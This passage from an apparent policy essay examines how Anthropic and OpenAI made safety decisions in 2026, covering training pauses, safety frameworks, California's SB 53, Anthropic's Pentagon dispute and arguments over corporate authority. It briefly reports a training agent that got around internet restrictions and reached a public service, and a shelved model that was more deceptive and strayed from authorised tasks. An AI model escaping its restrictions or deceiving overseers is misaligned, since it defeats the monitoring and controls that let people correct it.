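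Special votes also don't protect Anthropic from companies it depends on. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and about $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Several of its suppliers are also shareholders. Zinner noted that their contracts give them rights that their shares don't, including over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. There is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to influence a decision about safety. But Microsoft helped to reverse the OpenAI board's decision in 2023 even though it had no vote there.

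The people who bought shares in November knew about the founders' votes and accepted them. Their consent gives the founders a good claim to overrule other shareholders, but it doesn't cover people who never bought shares.

### A prospectus for investors

Nearly everything the public knows about these arrangements comes from the prospectus that Anthropic wrote for potential investors. American law makes a company liable for misleading investors in such a document, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate. But no regulator vouches for the contents, and Anthropic had to state on the cover that the Securities and Exchange Commission had not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

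The filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz thought this was not nearly enough. He complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated controlling its models as a fairly ordinary problem, and played down how much it would sacrifice for safety. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission and still sound like a normal company. Anthropic expanded its treatment of AI safety in an amendment in early November, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

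Part of the problem is that a prospectus is the wrong place to look for this information. Its risk section covers how investors might lose money, and a shareholder can't lose more than the price of the shares. Someone who has never heard of Anthropic could die in a disaster caused by one of its models, but the company has no reason to address her in a prospectus. Investors need to know whether such a disaster would ruin the company, while she would want to know how likely it is, what Anthropic has done to prevent it and who could stop it.

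Legal liability may also explain some of the restraint that Mowshowitz disliked. A company that promises investors it will give up billions of dollars for safety could be sued if it doesn't, so its lawyers have good reason to tone the promise down. Dario Amodei spoke much more freely at the Nasdaq ceremony, where his words were harder to enforce than a promise in a prospectus. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that he said "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start.

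The prospectus was also an unreliable guide to what Anthropic would do next. Mowshowitz inferred from it that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

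## Who decided to withhold models and pause training in 2026

At least five times in 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI held back a model or stopped training one, and Anthropic's delay was the last. No regulator ordered any of these decisions. Amodei called his company's latest steps "voluntary and unilateral", which describes all five. The decisions still affected people who had no dealings with either company, because a model that can break into computers endangers bystanders and delaying a model postpones any good it might do.

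| When | What the company did | Who decided, as far as is public | Rule behind it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations | "The company" | Apparently none that required it | Safeguards were not ready |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and postponed its largest run | "We" | Preparedness Framework, in part | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking |
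| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models | Not clear | OpenAI was still writing one | A model had reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Not clear | OpenAI's own alignment standards | The model fell short in tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model | "We" | A higher standard, which Anthropic had just adopted | Better security and alignment |

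### The last word on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could cause severe harm: helping make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Each ability has two thresholds. A model is "High" in hacking if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model is "Critical" in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI promised that it would then halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards.

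Staff test each new model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation that "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject. Stokel-Walker reported that in practice this means Altman or someone designated in his place. Six months after the framework came out, the attorneys general secured the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not updated the framework to mention this power.

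OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, publicly acknowledge the change, find that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

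Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gadinis, the 2023 version was the first policy of its kind to tie safety tests to capability thresholds, and two rivals adopted similar frameworks within months. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision on a release. They had to share their decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead, but did not need approval from either. The officer then was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Anthropic originally promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it turned its strictest measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

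### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause on 18 August. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. This stage of training rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. On 7 August, the company had concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level in hacking. Among the new precautions, monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models being monitored.

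OpenAI signed the statement as a company and wrote "we" throughout. It did not disclose whether Altman, the Safety Advisory Group or the nonprofit's committee had ordered the pause, or whether anyone had objected. It mentioned no outside organisation that had helped to decide, but said it intended to involve some later. It was more specific about who should stop work in future. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if the monitoring system raises its most serious alarm and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

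The framework arguably required more than OpenAI did, since it calls for a halt to development when a model is Critical, and OpenAI let some of Astra's training continue under tighter security. OpenAI could answer that its finding was only preliminary, or that by August it had specified the necessary safeguards. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising them. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not done so. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold until there was more evidence of alignment. It may have gathered that evidence in time, but OpenAI itself decided how much was enough.

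The September pause followed a similar course. An agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the agent had exploited a configuration error. On 28 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document a frontier model's safety before continuing its reinforcement learning. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework for it.

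By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before staff could use a research model, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. This improves on a rule that dealt mainly with releases. But no American regulator has to approve OpenAI's training runs, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator that its plane is safe.

Also on 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Of the five decisions, this one looks most like a safety rule working as intended, because OpenAI withheld the model over its test results. However,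 Jain's explanation doesn't show whether she, Altman or the nonprofit's committee made the decision, or whether the others agreed.

### Anthropic's limited release and its delay

Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to a limited group of organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not seem to have required this limited release, since its formal thresholds concerned weapons and automated AI research rather than hacking. In their prospectus letter, the founders recalled "ceding ground to competitors" while the company built satisfactory safeguards.

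Gadinis thought Anthropic had been clear about its choices and its reasons, and the company had also discussed the model's abilities with US officials. But besides keeping a dangerous product off the market, Anthropic decided whose software would get this protection first when it chose who could use Mythos. The partners it named at the launch were mostly large American companies. That choice was defensible because people all over the world depend on those companies' software. But a hospital in Peru with its own unusual system had no way to apply to Anthropic for access, or to anyone else for a review of the list.

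Two months before the November delay, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In the passage on the delay, which StanislavKrym quoted, he wrote that "we recently decided" to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He said that no incident had prompted the decision. He didn't say there who "we" were, what the new standard was or whether the board and the trustees had approved the decision. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from the teams that make its models more capable, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

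Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic had maintained that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. That position is compatible with its later one, since a more capable model may need better safeguards. But Anthropic moved from one to the other in about three months, based on its own assessment.

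Outsiders cannot easily confirm that the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic has also begun to work with outside evaluators, who would be well placed to notice because they have access similar to its staff's. But they work there at Anthropic's invitation and cannot force it to delay.

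### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a company breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI's mission has no such penalty, so the statute adds an outside forum and a possible consequence, both of which Bovens thought accountability needed.

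OpenAI still writes most of the standard. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework and meant to satisfy SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain called the new document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework, and noted that the penalties apply to the new one.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
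|---|---|---|
| Can California penalise a breach? | Apparently not | Yes |
| A model that can attack many well-defended critical systems unaided | "Critical": halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | "Tier 3": no automatic halt |
| Models that only OpenAI's staff use | Covered | Covered in some cases |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will use them for testing if it thinks a model warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may" consult them |
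| Smallest disaster covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |

The last row shows that the newer document is not weaker in every respect. It also refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, and a determined attorney general might argue that this makes those details enforceable too. On hacking, the two documents describe the most dangerous kind of model in almost identical words, but only the Preparedness Framework, which carries no penalties, commits OpenAI to stopping development of it. If OpenAI had trained Astra at full speed throughout August, it might have broken that commitment without owing California a penalty.

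A company that writes its own safety framework, and is fined only for breaking it, has a reason to promise little. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring the framework to cover certain subjects, and a company that makes a material change must publish it with a justification within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risks and how a company manages them, so Anthropic might face a penalty if its delay turned out to be a sham. But a $1 million fine is 0.0002% of what OpenAI was worth in October 2025, so the threat of a public finding against the company probably matters more than the money.

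### Whether the missions made the difference

Supporters of these structures can point out that the companies gave up revenue and time to benefit people who weren't their customers. Both companies' legal duties allowed their directors to do this. The missions may also work through recruitment. Amodei wrote that many people had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people do, he said, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a mission can influence companies that don't share it, through the people they want to hire.

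None of the five decisions clearly required a corporate mission. OpenAI's pauses in August and September both followed security failures, and a carmaker without a mission would also stop production if its brakes failed. Fifteen states had also demanded an explanation for the Hugging Face incident before the August announcement. Mythos, GPT-6.1 Astra and the November delay are better evidence that missions mattered, because the companies acted before those models had caused a public disaster. Even so, an ordinary company might have withheld Mythos for fear of lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes compel its choices in ways outsiders can't easily see.

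The companies' structures could have compelled caution in some of these cases if the executives had not chosen it, but nothing public shows that either structure did. If Altman had decided to release GPT-6.1 Astra despite its test results, the nonprofit's committee could have stopped him, and its chair had testified that it had formally delayed models twice before. OpenAI's structure was better equipped to stop a release than a training run. If Amodei had started pretraining in November as planned, he would apparently have broken no rule, since the higher standard was new. Directors chosen by the Trust could have objected, provided they knew about the problem and had the votes.

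On present evidence, executives made most of these decisions, using their wide discretion cautiously. Their missions may well have influenced them, and a founder who has spent years recruiting people to a safety mission would be embarrassed to ignore it. But the same executives could have gone ahead, and they could resume when they liked. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were "a good first step". He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

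### How much one company can delay

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. The estimate depends on the assumptions of their model, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's competitors are still training and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research.

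Six weeks might still help Anthropic a good deal with security and alignment, but the estimate shows that Anthropic could not set the pace of AI for everyone else even if it had the right to. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability appear within a whole jurisdiction, and suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start. Amodei also wants legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

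Anthropic has said that an industry-wide pause would hold only if the leading laboratories joined and could credibly show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he didn't think this was "a genuine call to slow down". The November delay is some evidence against his view, though a company that expects its rivals to keep going has little reason to wait much longer than six weeks. The dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is that each laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down but fears being the only one to do so.

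A single company has much more power to speed things up than to slow them down. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, before software makers had fixed the weaknesses it could find, attackers could have started using it that day, and caution at OpenAI or Google would not have stopped them.

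## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use

In February 2026, the US government tried to overrule Anthropic on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War) use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The government responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. By contrast, no government is publicly known to have pressed Anthropic or OpenAI to go ahead with a model they were holding back.

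### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's terms were looser than other customers', allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always ruled out the two disputed uses. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

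In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, Amodei explained why. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, Anthropic worried that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". For instance, an official may lawfully read one person's public posts, but the legislators who allowed this were not thinking of software that could read everyone's posts and compile a file on each person.

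On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

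Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's request on 26 February. He said Anthropic understood that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree to the request. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and announced that no company that worked with the military could do any business with it. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

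### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic. By then the government no longer maintained that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, which had been its main reason for calling the company dangerous. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

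The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed the other designation and in April refused to suspend it while considering the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military procurement during a war, in reasoning quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length.

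| | Designation under a 2010 law | Designation under a 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, as the majority read it |
| Ruling | Lin found it unlawful | D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy |
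| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | A chance afterwards was enough |
| What the loser did next | The government planned to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Both rulings can stand because the laws define the risk differently. The D.C. Circuit's majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its systems. Anthropic argued in its petition of 13 October that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

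The lawsuits are about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its demands, beyond taking its business elsewhere. No one disputed that the Pentagon could do that. Lin emphasised its freedom to do so, and Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Neither court had to decide whether the military should use AI for the two purposes.

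### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI's published terms also let the Pentagon use the company's models for all lawful purposes. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei dismissed the agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater".

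Amodei was not a neutral judge of OpenAI, a rival that had just taken his customer. But he identified the right question, which is whether OpenAI's limits prohibit anything the law allows. If they don't, they don't address Anthropic's worry that surveillance law is out of date.

It is not publicly known whether the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the military contract. The restructuring agreements leave open whether such a contract counts as a safety decision. If OpenAI treated it as an ordinary business decision, its directors were allowed to consider the revenue as a reason to approve it.

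### An elected government and an unelected supplier

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Americans can vote out a president, or his party, over how he fights a war, but they cannot vote out Amodei. Thayer (2026) made a more moderate argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

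The best evidence for this view comes from Michael, who said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. This would have given Anthropic more power than a flat ban, though the company may have thought of it as flexibility. A commander who knows months ahead that Claude is banned for a task can plan to use something else, but if exceptions are possible, an executive in San Francisco could be deciding during an operation whether the commander's reasons are good enough. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operations beyond its usage policy, but Michael had reason to dislike having to ask the company for exceptions.

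He also had in mind a recent incident in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. A general might still worry about what the executive would ask next time.

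However, winning an election gives a government the right to direct its own forces, but not a right to any particular company's help on whatever terms it likes. Congress can require companies to help, and the Defense Production Act gives the president some power to do so. Hegseth threatened to use the act but didn't. His standard of "all lawful uses" also lets the government decide, at least initially, what is lawful, and voters can't punish it for surveillance they never hear about.

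### Refusing and deciding for others

A helicopter company has a contract to fly firefighters. It won't fly them in thick fog, because it knows what its aircraft can do. It also won't film people's back gardens for the local council, because it thinks that's wrong. The fire service can still send an engine by road, and the council can hire another pilot or buy a drone, so the company has decided only whether it will take part. It would be deciding for others if it could ground other companies' helicopters, or if its pilots turned back halfway to a fire whenever they disapproved of the mission.

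Anthropic's limit on weapons rests mainly on what the company knows about its own product, which the buyer may not know as well. Its limit on surveillance depends less on that knowledge. Anthropic's engineers can say what Claude would be able to find out about people, but they have no better claim than anyone else to say how much surveillance a country should allow. Anthropic doesn't need such a claim to refuse to take part, and it would be entitled to refuse even if it were wrong about surveillance.

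A condition on use goes further than a plain refusal, because it restricts what customers do with something they already have. But the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's conditions. It used Claude under them for about two years and gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after an 18-month vetting process.

### When only a few companies can supply

Very few companies make models as capable as Claude. If all of them refused the same military use, the government could not get such a model for that purpose, whatever voters wanted. The companies would together be setting defence policy, even though each had only refused to take part.

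A single refusal comes closer to that when the buyer has few alternatives, switching takes a long time, and the supplier can interfere with what it has already delivered. By this test, Anthropic had some influence over the Pentagon but nothing like control. OpenAI was ready to replace it the same day. By September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, seven months after the designation (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In the meantime, the installed models kept working, and Anthropic could not turn them off.

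The D.C. Circuit's majority reasonably objected that the Pentagon can't rely for long on models "that remain trapped in amber". It needs new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves during training. A supplier that can't alter an installed model therefore gains influence as that model becomes outdated, which happens quickly with AI.

So a company with few competitors should be more careful about how it refuses than a company with many. It should set its limits in advance, publish them and give the customer time to leave. Anthropic had stated its two limits clearly and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, though the idea of granting exceptions by telephone didn't meet that standard. If the government can't do without one company's product, it can ask Congress for the power to compel the company to provide it, and legislators would then have to debate how the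 product would be used.

The government has a great deal of power over suppliers too. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of sanctions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, also criticises the decision for leaving contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk. If refusing one contract term can get a company branded a threat to national security, few companies will refuse, and government control over suppliers will be a much bigger worry than suppliers'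 control over policy.

### People outside the United States

Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance protected only Americans. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, so people in Lagos or São Paulo had no comparable promise. The limit on autonomous weapons would have helped foreigners more, since they are much more likely than Americans to be the targets.

Hegseth's argument from democracy doesn't cover these people either. Venezuelans elected neither Trump nor Amodei, and American voters can't consent on their behalf to an operation in Caracas. A government that uses force abroad needs some other justification, such as self-defence or a treaty that the other country has accepted.

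This doesn't make Anthropic a representative of foreigners. It never asked them what they wanted, and they might disagree with one another. A Venezuelan might be glad that Claude can't choose targets, while an Estonian who relies on American forces for protection might want those forces to have every advantage over Russia. Anthropic could also have dropped the limit without telling either of them. But Anthropic needed much less authority from foreigners to keep Claude out of a weapon than the government would need to use the weapon against them.

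### What the mission and the Trust contributed

Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That purpose may well explain why it risked so much revenue. Its PBC status also gave its directors legal room to accept the loss, though a conventional board could probably have justified it too. OpenAI also has a mission to benefit humanity, and it signed with the Pentagon, so such a mission doesn't by itself determine what a company will do.

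There is no public sign that Anthropic's board voted on the refusal or that the trustees took part in it. Amodei conducted the negotiations and issued the statement of 26 February. The trustees have not said publicly whether they approved or had doubts.

Anthropic's mission didn't decide either case. Lin's reasons would have protected any supplier, whatever its legal form, that the government punished for criticising it. Bot Mutiny reported that the D.C. Circuit's majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

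## Arguments for and against a company's authority over outsiders

### What the companies claim

Anthropic's founders call themselves stewards of the company's mission, and OpenAI's leaders have made a similar claim. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote of the need for "deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build". The "we" could mean OpenAI or everybody. A steward usually works for an owner who hires her, tells her what he wants and can dismiss her, but humanity hired neither company, so they are at best volunteers.

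Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it passed each limit. They said society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they did not explain how society would make that decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to a company that didn't.

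OpenAI also has a small team that works on such questions. Its head, Dean Ball, announced in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) that the team's goal is to answer "how should free society be restructured" to protect individual rights and agency. Anyone may ask that, and universities and think tanks do, but they don't usually build the technology that makes the question urgent.

Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He wrote this on 25 November in reply to a report that people at his company favoured something quite different.

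### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on a view common inside Anthropic. Some employees believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems if it can do so safely. They argue that once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Likewise, they say, if AI could cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it make those decisions would be irrational, and perhaps unethical.

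Mills found similar ideas in Amodei's remarks. In February 2026, Amodei argued that people will want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions once society has had time to adapt. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people, using values that might derive from human ones. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

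Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". In remarks quoted by Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, he said that handing government to AI was "a terrible idea", but he had mixed views on letting AI finish a task such as designing a cancer drug.

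Amodei also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

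Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is sound, but some decisions are hard to place. The phrase "life-critical" covers both reading a liver scan and deciding which of two patients gets the only available liver. An AI that reads the scan is completing a task, but to allocate the liver it has to judge whose life to save first, which people have argued over for as long as surgeons have done transplants.

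The executives agree that humans should stay in control, but they say much less about which humans. If Altman alone gave instructions to a perfectly obedient superintelligent model at OpenAI, a human would be in control, but nearly everyone else would have no say. Amodei's principle that better decisions cannot justify taking self-determination away from people applies to a well-run company, including his own, as much as to a machine.

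### Authority on loan from the state

One argument for a company's authority is that it comes from the state. Ciepley's *Beyond Public and Private* (2013) rejects the idea that a corporation is just a set of contracts between private people. If seven friends start a business and it fails, an agreement among themselves can't stop a supplier from going after their houses, but the state can by granting the business limited liability. Ciepley argues that government gives corporations their legal personhood and their "internal governing authority", and he calls them "franchise governments". A defender of OpenAI or Anthropic could add that a company whose authority is delegated by the state has some right to make public decisions.

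A corporate franchise gives a company authority only over its internal affairs, such as managing its property and directing its staff. Delaware could not have granted authority over most outsiders, such as Kenyans, because it has no authority over them itself.

States have sometimes granted companies much more power. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600, and it eventually ruled much of India with its own army. But the company needed explicit grants of power to do so, and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation contains no such grant. The example also gives the argument little support, because the Indians the company ruled had authorised neither it nor the English Crown.

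Government inaction does not give AI companies authority to decide for the public. A defender might argue that it does, since governments know that these companies decide which models to release and mostly let them. But a town council that has not yet regulated fireworks has not thereby appointed anyone to hold a display. Ciepley wanted special rules for corporations because they are neither fully private nor fully public. His theory strengthens the public's claim to regulate AI companies without strengthening the companies' claim to decide for the public.

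### Good aims

Both companies say they aim at everyone's good. Even if they mean it and succeed, that doesn't give them authority over everyone. A dietitian who enters her neighbours' kitchens without permission and replaces their crisps with carrots may add years to their lives, but she has no right to do it.

The dietitian could have knocked and asked first, but some benefits can't be limited to the people who agree to them. A flood barrier protects the whole town or none of it, so the engineer who builds it can't leave out the one household that objects. The same is true of repairing a flaw in the cryptography that everyone's bank uses. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) counts benefit in an institution's favour when people couldn't get it in any other way.

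One argument against a company's authority over outsiders is that benefiting people isn't enough to justify deciding for them. One reason, especially awkward for a company with a mission, is that people disagree about justice and will go on disagreeing. They need a way to agree on who may decide in the meantime, and an institution cannot provide it by insisting that its own idea of the good is correct. Altman's view that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits is one such idea, and plenty of thoughtful people reject it. A company that cites those benefits to justify its right to make the trade-off is assuming the answer to the question in dispute.

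### Knowing better

The best-known version of the argument from expertise is in Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz holds that one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons she already has by obeying than by deciding for herself. Suppose a woman with kidney disease wants to see her grandchildren grow up, and her pharmacist tells her not to take ibuprofen. She serves her aim better by doing as he says than by reading about painkillers and deciding for herself, and he doesn't have to choose that aim for her.

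David Estlund replies in *Democratic Authority* (2008), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thought it a fallacy to infer that someone has authority because they are an expert. Political decisions bind people who may reasonably disagree about who the experts are, so the case for anyone's power over them has to be one they could accept.

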